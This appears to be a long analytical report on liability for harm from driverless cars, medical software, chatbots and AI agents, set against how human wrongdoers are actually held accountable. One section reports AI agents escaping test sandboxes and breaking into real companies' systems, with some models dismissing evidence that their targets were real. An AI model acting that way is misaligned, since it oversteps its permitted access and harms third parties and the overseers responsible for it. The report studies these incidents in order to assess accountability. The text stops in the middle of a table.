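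Much of the dispute over human benchmarks concerns unreported crashes. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to police, and raises the human rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would be smaller but still about 74%. The 32% figure is a national estimate, and underreporting may differ in the cities where Waymo operates.

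The choice of which human driver to compare the car with matters more for accountability. Waymo uses the average driver, which is the right comparison for deciding whether replacing that driver would save lives. Britain uses the careful and competent driver, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive or how often they crash. Waymo says it lacks the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers.

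The benchmark also leaves out freeways, so the 82% doesn't cover the driving that California has just banned. It doesn't cover other companies either. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* explains that firms must report crashes to NHTSA but not the miles they drive, and among these companies only Waymo volunteers that figure. Deaths are too rare to compare with confidence. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have had only about three over the distance Waymo has covered.

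The safety engineer Philip Koopman has argued that statistical claims of safety are not enough to win public acceptance. A good average safety record also doesn't determine who should pay for a particular crash, just as a surgeon with an excellent record is still accountable for operating on the wrong knee.

### Consequences for firms and for people

| Case | Criminal outcome | Civil outcome | Regulatory outcome |
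|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Safety driver: probation. Uber: no charge | Undisclosed settlement | Arizona suspended testing |
| Gardena, 2019 | Driver: probation. Tesla: no charge | $23,000 restitution from the driver; suits against both | Wider Autopilot recall in 2023 |
| Cruise, 2023 | Cruise: $500,000 fine for a false report | Reported settlement of $8–12 million | Loss of driverless permits; $1.6 million in penalties |
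| Benavides, 2019 crash | No charge reported against Tesla | Driver: undisclosed settlement. Tesla: $243 million, under appeal | Wider Autopilot recall in 2023 |
| Waymo on freeways, 2026 | None reported | None reported | Freeway ban and recalls |

Nobody in these cases went to prison. Sober drivers who stay at the scene usually do not either, so firms and people have fared about the same on this measure, though for different reasons. A court can decide not to imprison a driver, but it cannot imprison a company, and prosecutors did not charge any managers or engineers at Uber or Cruise over these crashes.

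Cruise's reported settlement was 55 to 80 times the $146,400 that motor insurance pays on average towards a critically injured person's medical costs and lost work. But the insurance figure excludes payments for pain, and a large delivery company might also have paid millions if its employee had run over and dragged a pedestrian.

A company with Waymo's crash rate could pay 5.6 times as much per injury crash as human drivers do and still pay the same amount per mile. Whether it should be allowed to keep the savings from crashing less often depends on whether "matching" the human record means matching it per injury or per mile.

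Firms have also lost permission to operate more readily than human drivers have. Arizona withdrew Uber's permission within about a week and California withdrew Cruise's within about three weeks, while hundreds of California drivers kept their licences after manslaughter convictions. But firms are treated more leniently for routine violations, since California's new notices for driverless cars carry no fine.

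This evidence comes from a handful of cases chosen because they were famous. They became famous because someone died, a company hid something or a jury awarded an enormous sum, so they probably overstate what companies usually pay. The counts of human drivers, by contrast, often include every pedestrian death in a city. Of the four main cases, only Cruise involved a fully driverless car, while the other three had a person at the wheel. Waymo's cars have been in about 180 injury crashes, and there is no public record of how many of those led to a claim, who was at fault or what anyone paid.

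## Harm in medicine, chatbots and AI agents

Patients injured by careless treatment hardly ever make a claim. Two large American studies found this by starting from injuries instead of lawsuits. Nurses and doctors reviewed random samples of hospital records and judged which patients had been injured by their treatment and which injuries were due to negligence. The researchers then searched insurers' files for claims by the same patients about the same care.

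### Medicine: a clear standard that patients rarely enforce

The first of these, the Harvard Medical Practice Study, reviewed 30,121 records of patients hospitalized in New York in 1984. Localio and colleagues (1991) matched its findings to malpractice claims. Of the 280 patients injured by negligence, eight had filed claims, or about 1.5% when the sample is weighted to represent the state.

New York has many lawyers and lawsuits, so Studdert, Thomas and colleagues (2000), in *Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado*, repeated the New York study in two less litigious states. They reviewed 14,700 records from 1992 and found 161 negligent injuries, only four of which had led to a claim. Even among the injuries that caused significant or major disability, they estimated the chance of a claim at 3.8%. The common estimate of the chance of a claim after a road crash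 is 55%, even counting people with nobody to blame.

The claims that patients did make often involved no negligence that the reviewers could find. This was true of 14 of the 18 claims in the Utah and Colorado sample, and ten of the 18 involved no injury from treatment at all. Eighteen claims is a small number, and records may leave out the mistake a patient is suing over, but claims and negligence also matched poorly in New York.

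Some negligently injured patients don't claim, partly because a sick patient can't easily tell a medical injury from the illness that brought her to hospital. Lawyers also have less financial reason to represent retired or poor patients, since lost earnings make up much of an award. In Colorado, the negligently injured patients who didn't claim were 60 years old on average, compared with 41 for those who did.

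Suppose a hospital's diagnostic software negligently injures 1,000 patients. At the rates found in Utah and Colorado, its maker would face 25 claims from them, mostly from the younger and better paid, and nearly 90 from patients it had not negligently injured. The data are more than thirty years old, but they are still a strong reason not to copy how liability has been enforced in medicine.

The written standard is much more useful. A doctor must show the care of a reasonably competent doctor, and a court can hold software that reads the same scan to that standard, though courts have seldom had to so far. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, found so few decisions about medical AI that they looked at more than 800 injury cases involving software of any kind. Patients who sue the developer over defective software struggle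 to show what a safer design would have looked like. If a doctor relied on the software, patients can sue the doctor for malpractice, and the court asks whether a reasonable doctor would have relied on it for that patient.

Professional bodies have mostly left responsibility with the doctor too. The Federation of State Medical Boards advised in 2024 that doctors who use AI remain responsible for the care they give. In 2025 Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School, who co-authored a report on medical AI from the journal *JAMA*, warned in the Guardian that patients may struggle to prove fault because they can't see how a system works and because the doctor, hospital and developer may blame one another. A doctor who has thirty seconds to approve a program's reading of a scan could easily become a moral crumple zone, blamed for an error they had little chance to prevent.

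Software could make medical injuries easier to trace, though. If a hospital learns that a program misreads one kind of tumour, it can search for every patient the program assessed, which it can't do for a doctor who was tired on certain afternoons. If somebody tells those patients, many more than 3% of them might claim.

### Chatbots: the suits so far

Megan Garcia brought the first widely reported suit over a chatbot and a suicide after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died in Florida in February 2024. He had spent months talking to a persona on Character.AI, a service that lets users chat with invented characters. Garcia sued the company and Google, and in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In January 2026 the companies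 agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided who was at fault.

OpenAI faces many more cases. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT gave him explicit instructions, according to AM 860 The Answer's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*. OpenAI replied that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers another mother's suit, which blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents plaintiffs, announced three further suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

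Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* describes the suit as the first of its kind by a state. Eight more states followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that these states mainly accuse the company of claiming without good grounds that its products were safe. California's courts have grouped many of the private suits into one coordinated proceeding. No jury seems to have reached a verdict in any of the OpenAI cases by early December 2026.

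### People who encouraged a suicide

Prosecutors have occasionally charged people for what they said to someone who then died by suicide. The best-known case is *Commonwealth v. Carter*. Michelle Carter was 17 when her boyfriend, Conrad Roy, killed himself in Massachusetts in 2014. She had encouraged him by text for days. When he had second thoughts and stopped, she told him by phone to continue, and she did not call for help. A judge convicted her of involuntary manslaughter in 2017, and the state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019. She spent just under a year in jail. Roy's mother also sued her, and they resolved the suit privately.

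Inyoung You, a student in Boston, pleaded guilty to the same offence in 2021 after sending her boyfriend thousands of abusive messages, and received ten years of probation. In Minnesota, prosecutors charged William Melchert-Dinkel, a former nurse who sought out suicidal people online and posed as a sympathetic young woman. The state's supreme court ruled in 2014 that the First Amendment protects merely advising or encouraging suicide, but that a state may punish assisting it. Melchert-Dinkel served about six months.

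These cases suggest that the law intervenes only in extreme situations, and that the same words may be a crime in one state and protected speech in another. They can't be used to calculate an enforcement rate, because nobody knows how many people have encouraged a suicide without being charged. The cases also depend on what the defendant knew and wanted. Carter knew that Roy was in danger at that moment and wanted him to go through with the suicide. Nobody at OpenAI or Character.AI was reading the conversations as they happened, so a prosecutor would have to look for recklessness in earlier decisions about design and testing.

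### A friend, a therapist or a product

Suppose a teenager tells someone every night for a month that she wants to die. The listener is kind and never encourages suicide, but never alerts anyone. The listener's duty to her depends on who the listener is.

| Comparator | What the law generally expects | Likely consequence if she dies |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | No general duty to get help | None |
| Therapist | A competent professional's care, including assessing the risk | Malpractice claim, possible loss of licence |
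| Product | A reasonably safe design and adequate warnings | Damages, if a safer design would have prevented the death |

A friend is a weak comparison for a chatbot, even if it sounds like one. Friends have few legal duties partly because they are untrained and unpaid, whereas an AI company employs experts and charges many of its users. A therapist is a better comparison when a chatbot gives advice that people normally pay a professional for. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence by drawing up a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication. A company will answer that it never offered treatment, and it may prefer to be compared with a publisher. In 1991 a federal appeals court held that a publisher was not liable to readers who fell ill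 after relying on its encyclopedia of mushrooms, because the ideas in a book are not a product.

Treating the chatbot as a product seems the best fit for most of these suits. The decisions in dispute, such as how readily the chatbot agrees with people and when it breaks off a conversation, apply to every user. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* describes a product liability suit in which a North Carolina couple allege that Google negligently released a dangerous version of its Gemini chatbot on school laptops. But product liability largely gives up on a human baseline, since a person isn't a product. The states' main claim doesn't need a human baseline either, because a court can decide whether OpenAI misled parents about safety without asking what a friend or therapist would have done.

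### AI agents that broke into real systems

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself. In July 2026 OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) report in *AI Gone Rogue* that the models took about 17,000 actions in under two days. They also note that OpenAI did not identify its models as responsible until days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion.

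Anthropic then searched its own records. By September it had disclosed four incidents, which it analysed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In each, evaluators gave a Claude model a hacking exercise and told it that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The models broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic found that the models acted recklessly and tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real, but it found no attempt to hide anything. Two of the first three organisations affected had not noticed the break-ins. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and the Indian Express in September.

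A person who knowingly did this would be committing a crime, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts, they would read "like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt" (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

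Ohm's substitution leaves out what the employee was thinking, and the main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, depends on that. Prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Anthropic's findings allow a rough test of how a human security tester would fare in the same position:

- Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company in its written reasoning, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. A tester who honestly made that mistake would have a good defence to a criminal charge, though the company could still sue for negligence.
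- Claude Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as simulated despite strong evidence that they were real. When Anthropic re-ran the episode with clearer evidence, the model still attacked, and it stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. A tester who behaved like this would be in much more trouble. In some cases prosecutors can rely on *willful blindness*, which Just Security defines as deliberately avoiding facts that would make one's conduct unlawful.
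- An internal research model stopped as soon as it concluded that its target was real, as a careful tester would. In most re-runs, however, it carried on.

A court can't convict a model, so it would have to consider what the company's staff intended, and they did not intend any break-in. Cohen and colleagues argue that the company could still be liable under a part of the Act that covers recklessly causing damage. In their view, a company may be reckless if it removes a model's safeguards, instructs it to hack and leaves it some connection to the outside world. But that provision still requires *intentional* access without authorisation, and only the damage can be reckless.

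Their human precedent has the same limitation. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers. Although he had not meant to cause damage, an appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had meant the program to enter other people's machines. OpenAI's staff, however, meant their models to stay inside the test. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, told Johnson he would not pursue a charge under the present statute. Elimu Kajunju, a cybersecurity lawyer, thinks this defence weakens with each incident because companies now know what their models can do, which puts them in a similar position to the New York driver who sped up after a warning. British law may also have a gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* asks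 whether it should be an offence to release such a system recklessly or negligently.

Legal action has so far been mostly civil. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 for creating a public nuisance and for unfair competition. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses the company of withholding information from investigators (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026). It also alleges more than 80 escapes from containment (Katz, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, 2026), though it is unclear what counts as an escape. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Bot Mutiny, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack*, 2026).

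### How often hackers face prosecution

Very few hackers ever end up in court. *To Catch a Hacker*, a 2018 report by the American think tank Third Way, estimated that fewer than 1% of incidents reported to the federal government lead to an arrest. Third Way has since acknowledged that the data behind this estimate are incomplete.

British figures are better. A survey for England and Wales, reported by the technology news site DIGIT, estimated about one million computer misuse incidents in the year to March 2024. Victims reported roughly one in 14 of them. In the same year, 199 offences under the Computer Misuse Act reached a first court hearing, according to a ministerial answer on the website Parallel Parliament. That is about one offence in court for every 5,000 incidents, or one for every 360 reported. The comparison is rough, because one defendant may account for several offences and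 the survey leaves out attacks on businesses. But ITPro's *Less than 1% of computer hacking offences resulted in prosecution in 2019* gives a similar rate from an older count, with 57 prosecutions from 17,600 reports.

Most hackers escape because the police never identify them or lack the resources to try, so these rates aren't evidence of leniency. An AI company that publishes a report on its own break-in has already identified itself. It should therefore be compared with hackers whom the police have identified and who admit what they did, but there don't seem to be any figures for that group. Morris was one of them, and he got three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of about $10,000.

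Human hacking cases therefore mostly fail at detection, while a case against an AI company would probably fail at proving intent. Both rarely end in a conviction, but equal conviction rates would be a coincidence. Trying to match the rates would also give AI companies a reason to keep quiet about break-ins, since the affected organisations often didn't know about them until the AI company told them.

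### Harm on a scale no person could cause

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that is 1.2 million people a week, while a busy therapist might see 30 clients. If ChatGPT responded well to 99.9% of these people, which would be an excellent record for a therapist, it would fail 1,200 every week. No person could fail that many people in a week, so nobody knows how a court would treat someone who did.

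Each failure can still be compared with what a competent person would have done. A court can ask whether a competent doctor would have missed a tumour, or whether a competent security tester would have noticed that the target was real. But when one flaw produces a thousand such failures, the closest precedents are companies that sold a dangerous drug or a faulty medical device. Knowing how individual doctors, friends and hackers are treated helps little in deciding what such a company should pay.

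## Experiments on how judges, jurors and the public assign blame

To test whether people judge machines more harshly than human drivers, researchers describe the same crash to two groups of people and change only whether a person or a machine was driving. Real cases can't easily answer this question because no two crashes are alike.

### Trial judges

Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022), in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, gave short written cases to 967 judges, nearly all of them trial judges, at training conferences in the United States and Canada. In every case, a taxi hits a pedestrian because glare from a mirrored building makes the road look clear, either to a human driver or to a self-driving car's sensors. The same company owns both kinds of taxi, and the judges read that both kinds have similar accident rates.

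In the first study, 531 judges divided the fault between the company and a pedestrian who was jaywalking and had just glanced at her phone. In the second, the other 436 judges read that the company had accepted full liability for hitting a man in a crosswalk. They decided how much to award him for pain and suffering from a severe concussion and a neck injury that still gave him headaches two years later.

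| | Self-driving taxi | Human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of fault on the taxi | 52% | 43% |
| Judges who put at least half the fault on the taxi | 67% | 51% |
| Average award for pain and suffering | $330,000 | $256,000 |
| Median award | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Judges who awarded nothing | 9 of 172 | 21 of 167 |
| Judges who awarded $1 million or more | 23 of 172 | 15 of 167 |

The nine-point gap in fault can determine whether a pedestrian recovers any damages, because in the three states where Rachlinski and Wistrich ran this study, a pedestrian who is more than half to blame recovers nothing. About 16 more pedestrians in every 100 would recover damages if they were hit by a driverless taxi than if they were hit by one with a driver.

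The result for damages is less certain. A few very large awards raised both averages, and the medians were the same. The gap between the averages was still statistically significant after Rachlinski and Wistrich adjusted for the skewed data and for differences between groups of judges. But 97 of the 436 judges gave no figure, many because they wanted more information. The gap was also concentrated among the 86 judges who identified as Republicans. They awarded an average of $365,000 against the self-driving taxi and $172,000 against the human driver, while Democrats awarded an average of $430,000 and $409,000.

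Some judges in the fault study read that the driver was named Brad, Bonnie or DeShawn. On average, they assigned 39% of the fault to Brad, 43% to DeShawn and 47% to Bonnie. These averages did not differ reliably from one another, and Bonnie's did not differ reliably from the self-driving car's. So how much more fault judges assign to a machine than to a person depends partly on which person they have in mind.

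### When the machine drives alone

Members of the public react similarly. In four experiments that Rachlinski and Wistrich review, Peng Liu and Yong Du found that people blamed automation and its makers more than a human driver for a similar crash, and thought the victim deserved more compensation. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People blame a vehicle's automated system more than its driver*, participants also judged the automated crash to be more severe, whether it injured or killed the victim. The researchers think stronger negative emotions explain this.

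The largest experiment suggests that the tendency to blame machines more than people is partly a first impression. Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, asked 2,647 people to investigate a crash at a busy junction, in which either a human taxi driver or a self-driving car hit another car and injured its driver. At first, the description didn't make clear what had gone wrong. People rated the self-driving car's blame at 64.0 out of 100 and the taxi driver's at 59.8, a small difference (0.16 standard deviations). If you picked one person at random from each group, the one judging the machine would give the higher rating only about 55% of the time.

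Participants then learned five facts, which the researchers varied at random: whether the driver or car intended the crash, whether it wanted one, whether it could foresee the crash, how well it generally drove, and whether it tried to avoid the collision. Stojilović and colleagues added the last factor, which they call *prevention effort*, to earlier models of blame. People gave less blame when the driver or car had tried to prevent the crash, and the 14 combinations of facts that drew the most blame all lacked this effort. Once people had all five facts, they blamed the human and the machine about equally.

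Participants blamed the self-driving car's company more than the human driver's taxi company (68.4 against 34.8), a very large difference by the standards of this research. They rated the blame of the car's programmer at 70.9 and that of the person who had taught the taxi driver to drive at 21.1. They also blamed the injured person slightly more when she had collided with the self-driving car (26.3 against 20.9). The gap between the companies might matter less in court, because a taxi company is generally liable for its drivers.

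The type of emergency matters too. In *The Blame Game*, Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues showed 206 people in Britain 18 illustrated stories combining six emergencies with three outcomes: a near miss, damage to property, or damage and an injury. Half the participants read that a person was driving and half that a machine was. In five of the six emergencies, such as a child running out from between parked cars, participants blamed the machine more than the human driver after an accident, but not after a near miss. Across all 18 stories, the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

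In the sixth emergency, passengers crossed in front of a stopped bus, and people blamed the human driver more. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people expect machines to react faster, but expect a person to realise that passengers may step out from behind a bus. In a follow-up experiment, reported in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023) found that the reversal depended on how far a human driver could have foreseen the danger. The later paper also reports the five-to-one split between emergencies, but the data apparently come from the same first experiment, so they don't independently confirm it.

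*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) tested whether people might blame a machine less than a human driver in novel situations, such as having to cross the centre line illegally to pass a stationary vehicle, and more in complex situations that call for fast calculation. In two studies, with 198 and 317 people, participants blamed the machine more in both kinds of situation. For simple situations, the second study was inconclusive. The test statistics imply an overall gap of roughly a quarter to a third of a standard deviation, though in the second study the machine drew reliably more blame in only two of the five stories. The difficulty of the situation affected blame more than whether the driver was a human or a machine. In the second study, average blame out of 100 was about 73 in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones.

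People may blame a machine for someone else's mistake. Rachlinski and Wistrich describe a driving-simulator experiment in which another car clearly caused the crash. Participants who drove themselves blamed the other car, but those who used the automated system blamed the system. This could matter for companies like Waymo, since another vehicle started most of the known serious crashes involving its cars in 2026.

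### When a person shares the driving

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, by Awad, Levine and colleagues, seems at first to contradict these results. Its five studies use scenarios in which a car kills a pedestrian. Most of the cars have a main driver and a backup that can override the main driver, and either can be a person or a machine.

In some stories, the main driver is on a safe course and the backup wrongly swerves into the pedestrian. Participants blamed the backup, with no reliable difference between a human backup and a machine one. In other stories, the main driver heads for the pedestrian and the backup fails to step in, so both make a mistake. Participants then held the human more responsible than the machine, even when the machine was the main driver. The gap was about 17 points out of 100 in each of the first two studies, 11 points when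 participants read realistic newspaper articles, and less than three points in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. The direction of the effect is therefore well established, but its size among the general public may be small.

The second study shows how this result fits with the harsher treatment of machines in other experiments. When a fully automated car failed to avoid the pedestrian, people rated it at 75.6. The machine's rating for the same mistake fell to 59.5 when it had a human backup, and to 48.5 when it was the backup to a human. Most of the other experiments compare a machine driving alone with a person driving alone, but Awad and colleagues compare a machine and a person in the same car, where the person draws some of the blame away from the machine and its makers.

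Liu and Du's results are harder to reconcile with the other findings because they studied cars in which a human supervises the automation. Their participants compared crashes caused by the automation with crashes caused by the human, rather than dividing blame between two parties who had both made a mistake. That removes most of the conflict, but Awad and colleagues found no reliable difference in blame between human and machine even when only one was at fault.

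Awad and colleagues worry that juries will be too lenient with the makers of driver-assistance cars, leaving them too little reason to improve the cars. The Benavides jury put most of the fault on the driver, but it was not lenient with Tesla, which it ordered to pay punitive damages.

These experiments also support Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone. TU Delft's *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* describes an experiment in which people mainly blamed the driver even though they recognised that the automation had made the crash harder for the driver to avoid. Passengers may also be blamed. In *Not in Control, but Liable?*, Zhai found that people in China and South Korea held the occupants of driverless cars, including robotaxis, more responsible than passengers in ordinary taxis. Participants thought the occupants should have foreseen what might happen if they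 used a driverless car, although they did not think the occupants had more control than taxi passengers.

### Where jurors put the AI's share of the blame

A court can't make an AI system pay, so any blame jurors would like to put on it has to go to somebody else. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (November 2026) tested where that blame goes, using 199 American adults as mock jurors. Each juror judged two of four cases involving generative AI: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript, and an AI system that deleted a business's data.

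The experiment had three phases. Jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI itself. They then learned that the AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and divided the fault again among the other three. Finally, they learned the legal rules that turn fault into money, and divided the fault once more with a calculator that showed what each party would have to pay.

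In the first phase, 69 of the 190 jurors who passed the comprehension checks (36%) assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. They blamed it most often in the cases about the manuscript and the deleted data, where the researchers had made the deploying company part of the chain of causes. The form listed the AI as one of four possible parties, which may have encouraged some jurors to blame it. Jurors who saw AI as more human-like were hardly more likely to blame it.

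Three jurors happened to divide the fault for the leaked manuscript the same way in the first phase, but they disagreed about what to do with the 15% they had assigned to the AI.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, first phase | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A, second phase | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B, second phase | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C, second phase | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

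Juror A gave the AI's whole share to the company. Juror B spread it in proportion to each party's existing fault. Juror C moved it to the victim and the user, and also reduced the company's share. Under comparative fault, a victim who lost $100,000 would recover $15,000 less from Juror C's verdict than from Juror A's.

Nguyen and colleagues call this *blame leakage*. How common it is depends on where the AI's share of the blame should go. One view is that the company should absorb all of it, as an employer answers for an employee. By that standard, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI (73%): to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23, and to both in 17. This count includes jurors like B, who left the relative fault of the three parties unchanged. If a proportional split is acceptable, blame leaked in only 26 of 95 verdicts (27%). The lower figure is the better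 measure of how often jurors turned against the victim or the user. But even a proportional split reduces the victim's compensation if she was partly at fault, and she may be unable to collect the user's share if the user has no money.

The third phase tested whether jurors adjust their findings to get the result they want. Some states have sharp cut-offs, such as a rule that a victim who is 50% at fault recovers nothing. Only 10 of 258 verdicts crossed a cut-off after jurors learned about it, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who were not told. Pooling the rules, Nguyen and colleagues estimated that knowing the cut-off made a verdict on the victim's side of it 3.9 percentage points more likely, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 7.6. One juror lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to allow damages, and otherwise repeated the same explanation as before. Others offered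 new arguments about the facts, and none of them mentioned the money.

The experiment had no version in which a human employee caused the same harm, so it can't show whether jurors treat AI companies more harshly than other companies. It does show that a company can avoid part of the blame that people would put on its AI, even when there is no driver to blame.

### Bias or a reasonable standard

Rachlinski and Wistrich conclude that the judges were biased. This is hard to dispute for the damages study, because the company had already accepted liability, the man's injuries were identical, and compensation for pain should depend on the injury. Judges may have pictured a faster impact, since human drivers often brake at the last moment, or let disapproval of the company raise the award, but neither would justify a larger award for the same headaches.

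The fault study is more open to argument. A driver dazzled by glare has a fraction of a second to react, while engineers can test for glare months in advance and correct the problem in every car. Believing that the firm had the better chance to prevent the crash is a good reason to assign it more fault, and Rachlinski and Wistrich accept that the judges might reasonably have thought this. They had told the judges that both kinds of car have similar accident rates, but two drivers with equal records can still have had very different opportunities to prevent a particular crash.

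Greater capacity to prevent harm can't be the whole explanation, though, because people blamed the machine less than the human driver in the bus story. Buses stop every day, and a company has plenty of time to program its cars to slow down beside them, so its advantage in planning is at least as great there as with a falling tree. People seem to have considered what the machine could notice in the moment and overlooked what its makers could have prepared for. Jurors who reason this way would blame companies too much for some freak accidents and too little for predictable ones.

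Franklin and colleagues also found evidence against the idea that people blame machines more because they think machines drive better. After reading the stories, participants rated a mistake as slightly more likely from a machine than from a person, but still blamed the machine more. People may want machines to meet a higher standard before allowing them on the road, but the researchers could neither confirm nor rule out this explanation.

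Some of the harshness may be a response to companies rather than machines. Nguyen and colleagues summarise research by Valerie Hans, who found that jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals. Hans found no support for the simple theory that jurors make companies pay because they are rich, and the jurors she studied were also suspicious of injured people who sue. If jurors hold a robotaxi company to a higher standard than a private motorist, part of the reason may be that it is a company, in which case they would hold a bus company to the higher standard too. A higher standard seems reasonable where a company can do more than an individual to prevent harm, by training staff or testing equipment.

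Hans's finding can't explain why the judges responded differently to the two versions, because both involved the same taxi company. Any stricter standard for companies would add to that difference. A robotaxi firm that injures someone could face both effects if a court compares it with a private motorist, but only the effect specific to machines if the court compares it with a taxi firm that employs drivers.

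Even if bias explains the whole gap in the judges' decisions, its effect is small compared with that of a defendant's wealth. The judges' higher share of fault and higher average award together make the payment about 56% larger for the same injury. In the earlier example of the injured cyclist, the company paid almost 24 times as much as the underinsured driver without any bias.

### Limits of the experiments

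Nearly all of these results come from people who read a short description and answered alone. In a real trial, the company would present its safety record and call engineers to explain what they had tested. That evidence might narrow the gap, as the five extra facts did for Stojilović and colleagues' participants, but those facts were about the crash, not years of engineering decisions. Real jurors also deliberate, which none of the mock jurors did. Discussion could correct a hasty reaction, or it could turn a small majority against the machine into a unanimous verdict. Franklin and colleagues expect social influence and press coverage to widen the gap.

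Many of these attitudes were also measured years ago. Awad and colleagues ran their first three studies in 2016 and 2017, and Rachlinski and Wistrich surveyed their Texas judges between 2017 and 2021, when hardly anyone had ridden in a driverless car. Rachlinski and Wistrich think the effect may fade as the cars become familiar. In their damages study, the effect was somewhat weaker among more experienced judges, though that result was only marginally significant. The Society for Risk Analysis describes a field experiment by Liu's team in which 300 people rode in a partly automated car and trusted such cars more afterwards. Repeating the judges' experiment in Phoenix or San Francisco, where driverless taxis are now ordinary, would be a good way to test whether familiarity weakens the effect.

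The experiments also start with a case that somebody has already brought, so they don't measure whether an injured person would make a claim, whether a lawyer would accept it or whether a prosecutor would file charges. Most harms caused by human drivers never get past these steps. Harsher judges could affect them, because lawyers choose cases partly by what they expect to win, but we can't tell from a nine-point difference in fault how many more cases lawyers would take.

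## Arguments for matching, exceeding or ignoring the human record

Many people blame a machine more than a human driver for the same crash, but that doesn't show that the law should. Most writers argue about the legal standard as written, so their arguments need some adapting before they apply to the enforcement record, in which most drivers who cause harm escape serious punishment and many pay for only part of the losses.

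### Matching: like harms, like treatment

The simplest argument for matching the human record is fairness. If a driver and a driverless car each break a cyclist's leg by making the same mistake, it seems arbitrary to make the driver pay a fraction of the cyclist's losses and the manufacturer pay all of them.

*The Reasonable Computer* (Abbott, 2018) argues that the law should encourage people to use machines that are safer than humans. When a computer replaces a human driver, injuries that used to fall under negligence fall under product liability, which is usually stricter. The law can therefore make switching to a computer more expensive even when the switch prevents injuries.

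The lawyer Peter Huber made a broader version of this complaint in 1985. *Risk, Courts, and Agencies* explains his distinction between private risks, such as those from cars and wood stoves, and public risks, which come from new or complex technologies such as chemical additives. Huber thought courts were too hard on public risks and so protected older, often greater dangers from competition. Driving, a private risk when millions of people do it, becomes a public risk when a single company's software does it.

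Fear of lawsuits could also delay safer cars. Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, call manufacturers' concerns about liability one of the greatest roadblocks to faster deployment, and conclude that the concerns are justified. Since then, Waymo has driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver under existing liability law. Liability has not kept driverless cars off the road, though it might have led a smaller company to give up.

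Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, also wants to keep conventional liability, and considers calls to overturn it ahistorical and unnecessary for protecting victims. But he would make fault easier to establish by letting the robot "speak for itself". This would match the written standard for people but depart further from how it is enforced against them, because more injured people could prove their case.

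The cyclist could use the fairness argument in her own favor. Her leg is just as broken whoever hit her, so treating like harms alike could equally mean that she recovers all her losses from either defendant. I think this answers the argument from fairness well, but it doesn't answer the argument from safety, which depends on the numbers.

### When full liability favours the safer option

Suppose that over the same mileage, human drivers cause ten injuries and driverless cars cause two. Suppose also that each injury costs $100,000 and that the drivers and their insurers pay 40% of the losses.

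| Rule | People pay | Machine pays | Machine's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
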